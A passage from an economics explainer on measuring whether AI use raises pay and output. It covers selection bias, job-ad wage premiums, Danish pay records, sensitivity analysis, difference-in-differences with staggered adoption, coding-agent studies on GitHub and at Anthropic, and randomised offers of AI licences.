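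| Occupation | Professionals, managers and office workers use it more | Exaggerates the benefit |
| Employer encouragement | Encouraged workers use it more, and productive firms encourage more | Exaggerates the benefit, if productive firms pay more |
| Earlier earnings | Danish users earned more before chatbots arrived | Exaggerates the benefit |

Most of these traits make AI look better than it is, but age, the strongest predictor of use in the Korean survey, makes it look worse. Adjusting only for age could therefore make a comparison less accurate by removing the one bias that was offsetting the others.

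### A 62% premium for AI skills

PwC, a professional services firm, publishes an annual study of job advertisements. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) puts the average wage premium for workers with AI skills at 62%, up from 57% a year earlier. The premium ranged from 16% in government to 118% in consumer markets.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) covers more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories, so it measures the pay that employers offer for jobs requiring AI skills, not what happens to a worker who starts using AI. It defines AI specialist jobs as those that require advanced skills such as prompt engineering or machine learning. The 62% pay premium for these jobs gives no reason to expect a similar raise for someone who drafts emails with a chatbot.

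It is unclear what PwC holds constant when it calculates the wage premium. In the methodology appendix to *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), PwC explains how it measured exposure to AI, changes in skills and productivity, but gives no formula for the premium. It does not say there whether it compared jobs of the same seniority, or at the same employer.

Seniority alone could produce a premium of this size. Suppose junior jobs in an occupation pay $40 an hour and senior jobs pay $80, whether or not the advertisement mentions AI. If four-fifths of the jobs that ask for AI skills are senior, their average pay is $72. If only one-eighth of the other jobs are senior, their average pay is $45. The jobs that ask for AI skills then pay 60% more on average, even though AI skills don't raise pay at either level.

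The reported wage premium has also risen suspiciously fast. Campus Technology's *AI Skills Boost Wages for Some, Redefine In-Demand Occupations* (2024) reports an average of up to 25% from that year's edition, and Javaid and Barabas, in *AI linked to an increase in productivity growth and wage premium*, give 56% for the next. Employers probably did not double the premium they would pay for the same skill in a year, though they may have begun to value AI skills more. A change in which jobs require AI skills, or in how the premium was measured, could also produce such a jump.

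Another headline figure in the 2026 release has a selection problem. PwC reports that "super-star" companies in the sectors most exposed to AI raised their labour productivity by 163% from its 2018 level. According to the appendix, PwC identified these companies by ranking the firms in those sectors by productivity growth and keeping the top fifth. Companies chosen this way will have grown fast whether or not AI helped them. A fairer comparison would be with the fastest-growing fifth of companies in the least exposed sectors.

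### Same firm, same occupation, same county

Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, also studied job advertisements but said exactly what they compared. They used 53 million American postings from 2020 to 2024 that stated a wage, and looked for "new" skills, which they defined as those employers had hardly ever requested in 2010 and 2011. They also controlled for the number of skills listed, so that they would not attribute higher pay to new skills when a job simply required more skills.

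Postings with at least one new skill offered 6.5% higher pay than other postings when the regression adjusted for occupation, industry and county. The premium fell to 4.3% when the regression also adjusted for firm, because high-wage firms ask for new skills more often. It fell to 2.4% when the regression compared only postings with the same firm, detailed occupation, industry, county and year.

Koll and colleagues divided new AI-related skills into those for building AI tools and those for using them. Within firms, after adjusting for occupation and county, developer skills carried a premium of 9.2% and user skills 4.0%. In the tightest comparison, the premiums were 5.9% and 1.4%, respectively.

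PwC and Koll and colleagues measured different skills in different sets of countries, and an AI skill that was already common in 2010 would not count as new. Bias therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between these figures and 62%. The fall from 6.5% to 2.4% is more informative because it concerns the same skills in largely the same postings. More than half of the 6.5% estimate reflected where the jobs were and which employers offered them.

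Even the tightest comparison may leave some bias, because a firm can advertise for a junior and a senior analyst in the same county and year and ask only the senior one for a new skill. Controlling for the firm can also remove part of a real benefit, as controlling for occupation can in Krueger's study, because a new skill may help someone get into a better-paying company. Koll and colleagues' 2.4% is therefore a better estimate of how much an employer adds to pay for a new skill than of how much a worker gains by acquiring one.

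### Breaking the premium into parts

Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire (2025), in *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?*, used a 2021 survey of workers in 29 European countries to identify people who wrote programs with AI methods such as machine learning. Depending on the controls, these AI programmers earned 12 to 24% more per hour than non-programmers with at least upper secondary education.

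AI programmers earned more than non-programmers, but most of that gap reflects the ability to program. Other programmers also earned more than non-programmers, and AI programmers earned only 4 to 8% more than other programmers.

Pouliakas and colleagues then split the pay gap between AI programmers and the rest of the sample with a method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Let W̄ be average log pay and X̄ the average characteristics of each group, and let β be what each characteristic is worth in a regression on both groups together. Then

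W̄(AI) − W̄(others) = [X̄(AI) − X̄(others)]β + remainder.

The first term is the "explained" part, the gap we would expect from differences in schooling, occupation and so on. Pouliakas and colleagues used a variant of this method that matches AI programmers with similar workers. Of the total gap of 0.23 log points, between 0.10 and 0.20 remained unexplained, depending on the characteristics they used.

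Neither the explained nor the unexplained part of the decomposition isolates the effect of AI skills. The unexplained part includes every trait the survey missed, such as talent. The explained part may include some of the effect of AI skills, because its largest contributor was how demanding the job was. About 59% of AI programmers had jobs with high skill requirements, compared with 29% of other programmers. Able people may get demanding jobs that happen to involve AI, or their AI skills may have helped them get those jobs. The decomposition doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

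The survey may also have counted too many people as AI programmers. They made up 7.9% of the sample but only 1.5% of those who answered by telephone. Pouliakas and colleagues think programmers may prefer online surveys. If some online respondents instead misunderstood the question, the true premium could be larger or smaller than the estimate, depending on who those respondents were.

### Danish users before and after ChatGPT

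Unlike the other studies, Humlum and Vestergaard's study had a record of what AI users earned before they could have used AI. With Denmark's statistics office, the researchers invited 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 replied, from 7,000 workplaces. The respondents worked in 11 occupations that suit chatbots well, including software development, accounting, journalism, teaching and office work. The researchers linked the survey answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

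Only about a fifth of the people invited replied, which is another possible source of selection. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for this by randomly varying the incentive to take part and found that the results did not depend on how willing people were to answer.

One study compared chatbot users with workers who neither used chatbots nor had an employer who encouraged their use. Among people of the same occupation, age, gender and experience, users earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged use and about 4% more if it did not. An economist with only the 2024 data could easily have reported these differences as the return to using AI.

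The pay records rule that out, because both gaps existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and neither grew afterwards beyond a slight upward trend that had begun earlier. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to estimate the average effect on earnings. Their estimate was close to zero, and they ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after the release. They also found no effect on hours.

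Pay did not change for daily users, for people who had started by late 2023, or for people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. This makes it less likely that a real effect was diluted by occasional users, who were included because a "user" was anyone who had ever tried a chatbot at work. No single occupation showed a significant effect, though those estimates are less precise. The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover any effect of later, much more capable tools on pay.

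Users were, however, more likely than non-users to have moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, their work in that occupation had increased by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was strongest among IT support staff and, to a lesser degree, office clerks, who can often choose their own tools and do not need a licence. Users who switched occupations tended to move into better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

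Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter new occupations by giving them expertise they would otherwise lack. They point out that users did not switch occupations more often than non-users before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that users are simply more prone to switching. But the survey recorded chatbot use after most of the switches had happened. People may turn to a chatbot because they have just started an unfamiliar job, which would also produce a gap in switching between users and non-users that appears only after 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility, which their data cannot exclude.

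The 12-point figure is even weaker evidence because it compares users who switched occupations with all other workers, most of whom did not switch. People often switch to get better pay, so the natural comparison is with non-users who also switched.

### Why pay did not move

The Danish result could mean that AI did not make these workers more productive, or that it did but their employers did not raise their pay.

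The reported gains are small enough to make the second explanation plausible on average. Users in the survey estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working hours. The estimates of the effect on pay rule out a 3% rise, which would match that gain in full, but allow a 1.5% rise, which would give workers half of it. A zero effect on pay is therefore compatible with a modest productivity gain.

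The lack of a detectable pay change among people who reported large time savings is harder to explain. Saving an hour a day frees an eighth of a normal working day. Rigid pay scales could explain the result for teachers, whose pay Danish unions and employers set centrally, but software developers negotiate individually and their pay did not change detectably either. Some workers may have overestimated their savings. Others may have accepted easier work instead of higher pay, as Humlum and Vestergaard suggest.

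Another possibility is that workers took most of the time AI saved them as leisure on the job, as Suh and Oh conclude from their Korean survey. Users said AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but the correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was 0.008. An employer who sees no extra output has no reason to pay more. In Denmark, by contrast, 85% of workers who saved time said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned breaks or leisure. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, and people may be reluctant to say they are idle.

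Pay records cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they do not measure what anyone produced. Users' survey answers at least match the pay records, since 97.7% of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Most researchers have no pay records from before AI, but they can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to erase their result. As the computer studies showed, the bias from such a trait is its effect on pay multiplied by how much the trait differs between users and non-users.

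If one standard deviation of ability raises pay by 15%, ability alone could explain the Danish gap of 9% only if users were 0.6 standard deviations abler than non-users with the same occupation, age, gender and experience. A researcher with only the survey would have to judge whether that was believable. The earlier pay records show that hidden differences, taken together, were this large.

A more systematic approach uses the measured characteristics as a guide to the unmeasured ones. If adding controls shrinks an estimate a lot while explaining only a little more of the variation in pay, further controls could plausibly finish it off. In the simple version of a method that the economist Emily Oster published in 2019, the remaining bias is

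k × (b₁ − b₂) × (Rmax − R₂) / (R₂ − R₁).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the estimates before and after adding the extra controls, and R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in pay that each regression explains. Rmax is the share that a regression with every relevant trait would explain. The number k measures how strongly the unmeasured traits are related to AI use, compared with the added controls. The analyst finds the k at which the bias equals b₂, which would reduce the estimated effect to zero. If this k is above 1, the unmeasured traits would have to be more strongly related to AI use than the added controls are to account for the whole estimate.

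In Koll and colleagues' analysis of AI skills, extra controls that limited the comparison to the same combination of occupation, industry and county raised the explained share from 0.754 to 0.837.

| Skill in the posting | Premium before extra controls (logs) | Premium after (logs) | k that erases it if Rmax = 0.90 | k that erases it if Rmax = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
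| Developing AI tools | 0.088 | 0.057 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Unmeasured differences between jobs, such as seniority, could account for the entire pay premium for using AI tools, even if they mattered less than the controls already in the regression. The premium for developer skills is more robust, but how robust depends on Rmax, the share of pay variation the regression would explain if it also included all the unmeasured differences. Rmax is unknown, but it is probably below 1 because many postings give only a pay range, and the researchers' use of the midpoint adds measurement error.

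An estimate that barely moves when controls are added is not always reassuring, as Krueger's test scores showed. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employer encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot by 36.5 percentage points, or 34.7 after controlling for firm characteristics and each worker's tasks. They cite Oster's work to support this result. But firm age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so controlling for them could hardly have changed the estimate. Good management might affect both encouragement and use, and the test provides little evidence about that.

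### Negative controls for an AI survey

Sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden bias it would take to overturn a result, while a negative control, such as pencil use, can show that bias is present. A survey of AI use could include several negative controls by adding a few questions.

The best way to check whether AI users and non-users already differed is to compare their pay from before they had access to AI. Using a chatbot in 2024 cannot have changed someone's salary in 2021, so any gap between the groups in 2021 must have another source. Where researchers cannot link pay records, they could ask respondents for an old payslip or tax statement, though some will refuse.

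Researchers could also ask about habits that appeal to the kind of people who use AI but should not affect pay, such as switching a computer's display to dark mode. A free habit is a better test than owning a smartwatch, because well-paid people can more easily afford one. As with pencils, finding no pay premium for the habit is reassuring only if the people who have it resemble AI users.

A repeated survey allows one more test, which uses people who have not started using AI yet. If workers who first use AI in 2027 already earned more in 2026 than similar workers who never take it up, AI cannot have caused that difference. The test would miss cases where something else, such as a promotion, raises people's pay at the same time as they adopt AI.

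People who use AI only at home are a less suitable comparison group. Krueger made a similar comparison with home computers, but practising with a chatbot at home may well make someone better at their job.

### When the people who gain most adopt first

One defense of the raw comparison is that early adopters may choose AI because they are the ones it helps most. In that case, a large gap between users and non-users is partly a real effect of AI.

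Humlum and Vestergaard formalise this with a model in which each worker compares a personal benefit B with a personal cost C, such as the time it takes to learn the tool, and adopts AI if B ≥ C. If people who benefit more face costs no higher than others do, the first users are those with the largest benefits. The raw gap then has three parts:

raw gap = average effect on everyone + extra effect on users + baseline gap.

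In a hypothetical firm of 100 workers, AI would let 40 finish three more tasks a week and would not help the other 60. Learning to use it takes as much effort as one task, so only the 40 adopt it. Without AI, they would finish 10 tasks a week, while their colleagues finish 8. The raw gap is therefore 13 − 8 = 5 tasks. This is the sum of AI's average effect across all workers (1.2 tasks), the additional gain among users (1.8), and the baseline gap (2). Users gain 3 tasks each, but requiring everyone to use AI would not increase the output of the other 60.

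Controls may not separate these parts. Perhaps the 40 users are the only workers who like to experiment, and this makes them both better at their jobs and better with AI. Even a researcher who could measure that trait would then have no non-users with it to compare them to.

Some of the Danish evidence fits the model. Where employers offered training but did not encourage use or supply a chatbot, many more workers had tried chatbots than where employers did nothing, but users there were 6.5 percentage points less likely to report saving any time. We would expect this if training drew in people with less to gain. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest another possible explanation, which is that the training was mainly about avoiding misuse.

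The Korean evidence gives less support to the idea that people adopted AI according to how much they gained from it. If they had, the groups that use AI most should also save the most time. Workers in their twenties used it far more than workers in their fifties, but users in both groups saved about the same share of their time. This is not decisive, because the comparison includes only users, and the few older workers who took up AI may be those with an unusual amount to gain from it.

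Selection on gains makes it more striking that early adopters' pay did not rise in the Danish data. If early adopters benefit most from AI, their pay should have risen first.

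## Comparing the same workers before and after AI arrives

The Danish pay records tracked people's earnings after chatbots arrived, but not their output. Many companies can measure output directly because they log customer calls, code changes and contracts. They also know when each worker got access to AI. Researchers can use these logs to compare each worker's output before and after AI, then subtract the change that would have happened anyway.

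### Subtracting the ordinary change

Suppose a firm gives AI to one of its two teams. The table shows how many tasks each team finishes per worker per week.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that got AI | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Team that did not | 15 | 18 | 3 |

Comparing the teams afterwards gives a gap of 8 tasks, but the first team was already 5 ahead. Comparing the first team with its own past gives 6, but the other team improved by 3 without AI, perhaps because the firm fixed its slow computers. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second team's change from the first team's:

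(26 − 20) − (18 − 15) = 3 tasks a week.

The second team's change stands in for the change the first team would have seen without AI, which implies that the first team would have reached 23. This assumption is called parallel trends. The teams may start at different levels, but without AI their output must change by the same amount. Let Δ be the change in a worker's output over the period, and Δ(0) the change that would have happened without AI. Then

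Suppose a study measures the same workers before and after AI arrives, then subtracts the average change in performance among workers who didn't adopt it from the average change among those who did. The result equals AI's average effect on adopters plus the difference between how much adopters and non-adopters would have changed, on average, without AI. It therefore equals the effect on adopters only if both groups would have changed by the same average amount without AI.

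Subtracting each worker's past output removes the baseline gap, including every stable difference in skill. The braces now contain only the difference in how fast the two groups' output would have grown without AI. Parallel trends is the assumption that this difference is zero.

The estimated effect can also depend on whether growth is measured in tasks or in percentages. The second team grew by 3 tasks, which is 20%. If the first team would also have grown by 20% without AI, it would have reached 24 tasks, and the effect of AI would be 2 tasks instead of 3. When two groups start far apart, their trends can be parallel in tasks or in percentages, but usually not in both, so researchers have to justify which one they assume.

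### Adopting AI during a push for output

Suppose the first team took up AI because it had a product launch coming, and its manager also cancelled holidays and paid for overtime. The overtime alone would have raised output from 20 to 25. AI added only 1 task, but difference-in-differences still gives 3 because the other team had no launch. Comparing each worker with herself does not help, since the launch changed how much the same people worked.

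Researchers usually check whether workers who got AI and workers who didn't had similar trends in output before it arrived. If they did, their trends are more likely to have stayed similar without AI. But if a separate push to raise output began in the same week as the new tool, it would not show up in the earlier months.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how large this problem can be. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and ran their analysis on two tools that contain no AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software to run on any machine). In the week after people first used Docker, their commits (saved changes to code) were 413% above their usual level relative to a comparison group. For GitHub Pro, the jump was 137%. Neither tool is likely to make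 anyone several times more productive within a week, so people must tend to pick up new tools when they are about to do a lot of coding.

Most of the jump faded within about five weeks. The Docker estimate eventually settled at 23%, and the GitHub Pro estimate at 14%, which Demirer and colleagues treat as no effect. They therefore rely on the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. They also compare each adopter only with a developer who submitted code for review on the same calendar day a year earlier, so that both were busy at the start.

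These non-AI tools serve as a placebo test, as pencils did in the German wage surveys. They show that a study covering only the first month of AI use could report a very large gain even if the tool had no effect. They are less useful for estimating how much bias remains after 21 weeks, because someone who adopts an AI agent may be starting a longer project than someone who adopts Docker.

### When AI arrives at different times

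Firms rarely give everyone AI on the same day. With staggered adoption, researchers have usually estimated the regression

Y(i,t) = a(i) + m(t) + βD(i,t) + ε(i,t),

where a(i) is a fixed effect for each worker, m(t) is a fixed effect for each month, and D(i,t) is 1 once worker i has AI. Chen and Stratton used controls for worker and month in an early analysis of their data on software firms. With two groups and two periods, β is exactly the difference-in-differences estimate. With several adoption dates it can go badly wrong if the effect of AI grows over time.

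In the next example, two teams would each finish 10 tasks a month without AI. AI adds 2 tasks in a team's first month of use and 6 in its second. The early team gets AI in month 2 and the late team in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late team | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains 2 tasks and the late team gains none, which correctly gives an effect of 2. Between months 2 and 3, the late team gets AI and gains 2 tasks. But the early team, which already has AI and serves as the comparison, gains 4, so the effect on the late team appears to be −2. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero, although the true average effect over the three team-months of AI use is 3⅓ tasks.

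The early team is a poor comparison in month 3 because AI is still changing its output. In effect, the regression gives the early team's 6-task gain a weight of −½. If AI had added a steady 2 tasks, the early team's output would have been flat by month 3 and the regression would have given the right answer.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon set out this problem in 2021, and others, including Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, developed estimators that avoid it. These estimators compare each group of adopters only with people who do not have AI yet or never get it. They calculate a separate effect for each group and month, and the researcher chooses how to average them. If the example included a third team that stayed at 10 tasks without AI, such an estimator would recover the effects of 2, 6 and 2. Without that team, nobody could estimate the effects in month 3, because everyone would have AI. The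 same problem arises in a real firm once the last worker has adopted AI.

Growing effects are a realistic worry because AI companies keep improving the models behind their tools. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The estimated effect on their commits rose sharply after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise for people who had adopted GitHub's Copilot in 2022, and the model behind Copilot did not change during that period. This suggests that the rise came more from better models than from practice.

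Drawing the comparison group from the previous year keeps out early adopters and developers who seem to work without AI but use it privately. However, anything else that made coding activity grow faster in 2025 than in 2024 will count as an effect of AI.

### Customer support with an early model

The best-known rollout study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and agents could ignore the suggestions. About 1,300 agents got access, according to the NBER summary *The Economics of Generative AI*, which left many agents without AI for comparison.

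Access to AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Business Data Solutions' summary *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026) reports a gain of about 30% for low-skilled agents and about zero for high-skilled ones. The often-quoted figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices come from the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

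The month-by-month estimates show no sign that agents were improving faster than others before they got the assistant. This is evidence against the simplest kind of selection, in which managers gave the assistant to people who were already improving. It does not rule out the effects of other changes that came with access, such as closer attention from a manager. If the company sent each customer to whoever was free, as support centres usually do, agents also had less opportunity than programmers to save AI for suitable tasks.

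A resolved issue is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, because a customer got an answer. Agents could still raise the count by rushing customers off the chat. However, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved. The agents therefore seem to have handled more customers without serving them worse.

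The assistant used a version of GPT-3, and the data begin in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The 15% figure is good evidence about what that model did for people answering technical questions, but little evidence about current models, which can handle many such questions on their own.

### Faster coding at 718 firms

In software, researchers can follow work from the first line of code to the product. Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed assignments and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

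Chen and Stratton compare firms, rather than workers, by when they adopted AI. In their early analysis, they dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for the coding tools Copilot or Cursor. A keen programmer may start using AI just before a busy month, but she has less control over when her employer signs a contract. Firms first have to gather information, run a pilot and get approval from lawyers and security staff. Chen and Stratton argue that how long this takes varies for reasons unrelated to how fast a firm is growing.

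This is a reasonable argument about how long legal approval takes, but firms also choose when to start looking for AI tools. A firm that expects a big year may start sooner, and delays in legal approval don't remove that difference.

There are separate estimates for AI assistants, which suggest code as a person works, and AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review.

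| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed issues and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Agents had statistically significant effects on all three coding measures, while assistants had a significant effect only on commits. In the last row, an issue is a piece of work for a team, such as fixing a fault, and it counts as complete once the code is in use. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work, so it could still have risen by 5 or 10%, but not by as much as the 30% increase in code.

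Chen and Stratton tested whether engineers with AI complete the same number of issues but take on harder ones. They trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Code review did change after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of the submitted code needed revision. Engineers were producing code faster than their colleagues could check it. This backlog and the extra revision explain how a real gain in coding could add little to what the firm delivers. Firms did not visibly use the gain to cut staff either, since the estimates for agents rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%.

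### Eight times the code, a fifth more releases

Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains in coding, and a much larger gap between those gains and the gains in finished software. The table shows the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Autocomplete" means Copilot in 2022, which only suggested code as people typed. "Agents" are tools such as Claude Code that write and edit code while the developer works with them.

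| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases of software | +10% | +20% |

An increase of 741% means more than eight times as much code. A manager who measured productivity by lines of code would conclude that each developer now did the work of eight, but counting releases would show a gain of a fifth.

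The economists explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far the gain carries over depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the next stage's output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

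where θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in producing the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If θ were one half, the limit would be 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the supply of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and every further increase put together would add only another 5 percentage points. The gain shrinks again at each later stage where people have to review, test or decide.

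Each figure also averages the percentage changes of individual developers, which can overstate the growth in total output. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The largest percentage gains were among people who had coded little. Agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

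Second, the rows cover different people. A percentage change in releases can be calculated only for developers who had released software before adopting AI, and most had not. Among Claude Code adopters, the commit estimate covers about 17,300 people and the release estimate 2,800. The last row leaves out anyone who released their first program with AI's help, so that row may understate AI's effect on finished software.

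Selection also affects the estimates for individual tools. The estimated increase in commits was 199% for Claude Code and 43% for GitHub's own agent. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, which may appeal to expert programmers who would gain more from any tool. Demirer and colleagues say their method cannot separate a tool's effect from differences between its users.

These results differ from Chen and Stratton's 20% for commits partly because Demirer and colleagues studied people who definitely used AI, while a firm with a licence also employs people who rarely open the tool. If agents doubled the commits of those who used them and changed nothing for anyone else, a firm whose users did just a fifth of the coding would show a 20% gain. Some of the gap may also be bias, because individuals choose when to adopt. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026)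 estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 had about 24% more pull requests accepted than they would have had otherwise, which is closer to the firm-level figures. Savelieva points out that an accepted pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

A release has little value if nobody installs it, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find them.

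Of the outcomes in these studies, customer use comes closest to measuring the value of finished software, but it is studied with the weakest design. Developers with AI can publish in every marketplace, so there is no comparison group, and use of new apps might have fallen even without AI. The estimates for lines of code use a careful comparison group, but few people care about that outcome.

### Anthropic studies its own staff

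Anthropic, which had reorganised most of its work around AI, published a study of itself in October 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that as AI agents spread, staff produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. When they followed the same employees over time, they found that output rose as people took up new tools.

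The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026) reports that commits per engineer at Anthropic reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. But it also reports that the company tripled its staff within a year, its revenue rose sharply, and the share of technical hires in junior posts fell from 27% to 9%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

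Company growth alone could raise several of Anthropic's measures of output. A salesperson closes more deals when more customers want the product, and a clerk who pays bills handles more of them when the company receives more. A shift toward more experienced engineers can explain very little of the rise in code output, because the junior share of all technical staff fell only from 21% to 14%. Even if senior engineers made ten times as many commits as junior ones, that shift would raise the average number of commits by about 8%, and the actual rise was 410%.

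Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted AI agents with 74 who did not, using fixed effects for each person and each month. The amount of code that adopters added rose considerably after adoption. The comparison follows the same people over time, so a change in hiring cannot explain the rise. The month effects remove anything that raised everyone's output equally, such as a company-wide deadline.

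The problem of the busy month returns here because an engineer became an adopter in the first month with at least five agent sessions. Someone with a lot of code to write is more likely to reach five sessions than someone who spends the month planning or on leave, so output could rise at adoption even if agents were useless. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's warning that "tool adoption is not random".

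The 74 engineers who did not adopt are also an odd comparison group. At a company that makes AI agents and encourages employees to use them, people who rarely do may have unusual jobs. They were also exposed to AI indirectly, through projects they shared with colleagues who used it. The effect on adopters would look too large if non-adopters produced less because they spent more time reviewing those colleagues' code, and too small if they benefited from tools that adopters built. Because models improved throughout the period, the staggered-adoption problem could also bias the regression, although having some people who never adopted reduces it.

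The extra code might be of lower quality. Wilmers and colleagues compared agents' code with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the code base. According to Park, agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed. The design is strong because it holds the programmer, month and part of the code base constant, but it doesn't control for the task. If engineers gave agents the easy changes and kept the hard ones, equal deletion rates would mean that agents did worse on comparable work.

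The State of AI reports a separate analysis by Anthropic, which compared the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 and found an eightfold rise in the amount of code a typical engineer merged each day. The company itself called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. That is also a guess, since respondents had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI, and it comes from people who build the product.

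Part of the drift comes from a change in which tasks people do. In a 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with its model Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as making optional data displays. If the same share applied to a count of finished tasks, 73 of every 100 would have been done anyway, and the new ones would raise the count by 37%. The new tasks have some value, but people had judged them not worth doing by hand, so counting them equally with the others exaggerates the gain.

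Job redesign raises a different problem. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved redesigning jobs and workplaces around it. If a company redesigns jobs because of AI, the resulting gain is part of the effect of adopting AI in that way, and a company that buys the same licences but leaves its jobs alone should not expect the same gain. If the company redesigned jobs because it had tripled in size, the redesign is a confounder. Anthropic probably redesigned jobs for both reasons, and a regression on adoption dates cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

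The staff data are more convincing on questions that don't depend on what would have happened without AI. Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites an estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week. A week has only 168 hours, so people at Anthropic cannot be reading most of what their agents write. This fits the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found in other firms. But Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

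The records could also support a better test of AI's effect if a new tool reached some teams weeks before others for reasons unrelated to their workload. Comparing those teams would separate the tool's effect from the company's growth. The test could count the features that customers still use six months later, a number engineers cannot raise simply by producing more code.

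## Giving AI to people at random when not everyone uses it

Engineers at Anthropic chose when to start using AI, so a busy month could be mistaken for an effect of AI. A firm avoids this problem if it assigns AI licences at random. But this randomizes only who gets a licence, not who uses AI, because some people with a licence never open the tool and some without one get AI elsewhere.

Researchers who randomise the offer of AI don't control who uses it, but they don't have to forbid it to anyone. This makes recruitment easier. A growing number of developers turned down the trial by Becker and colleagues because they didn't want to work without AI.

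### From the offer to the effect of use

Suppose a firm offers AI to a random half of its staff. Out of every 100 workers, 20 would use AI with or without the offer, 50 would not use it either way, and 30, called compliers, would use it only if the firm offered it. Because the offer is random, both halves contain roughly the same mix, so about 50% of workers with the offer use AI, compared with about 20% of those without it.

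The offer makes no difference to the 70 workers who would behave the same way regardless. Any gap in average output between the two halves must come from the compliers:

offer effect = share of compliers × effect of use among compliers.

The firm can't pick out the compliers, because a user who received the offer may be someone who would have used AI anyway. But it does know their share, which is the difference in use between the halves. Let Z = 1 mark people with the offer and Z = 0 everyone else, with Y for output and D for use as before. Then

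effect of use among compliers = {E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]} / {E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]}.

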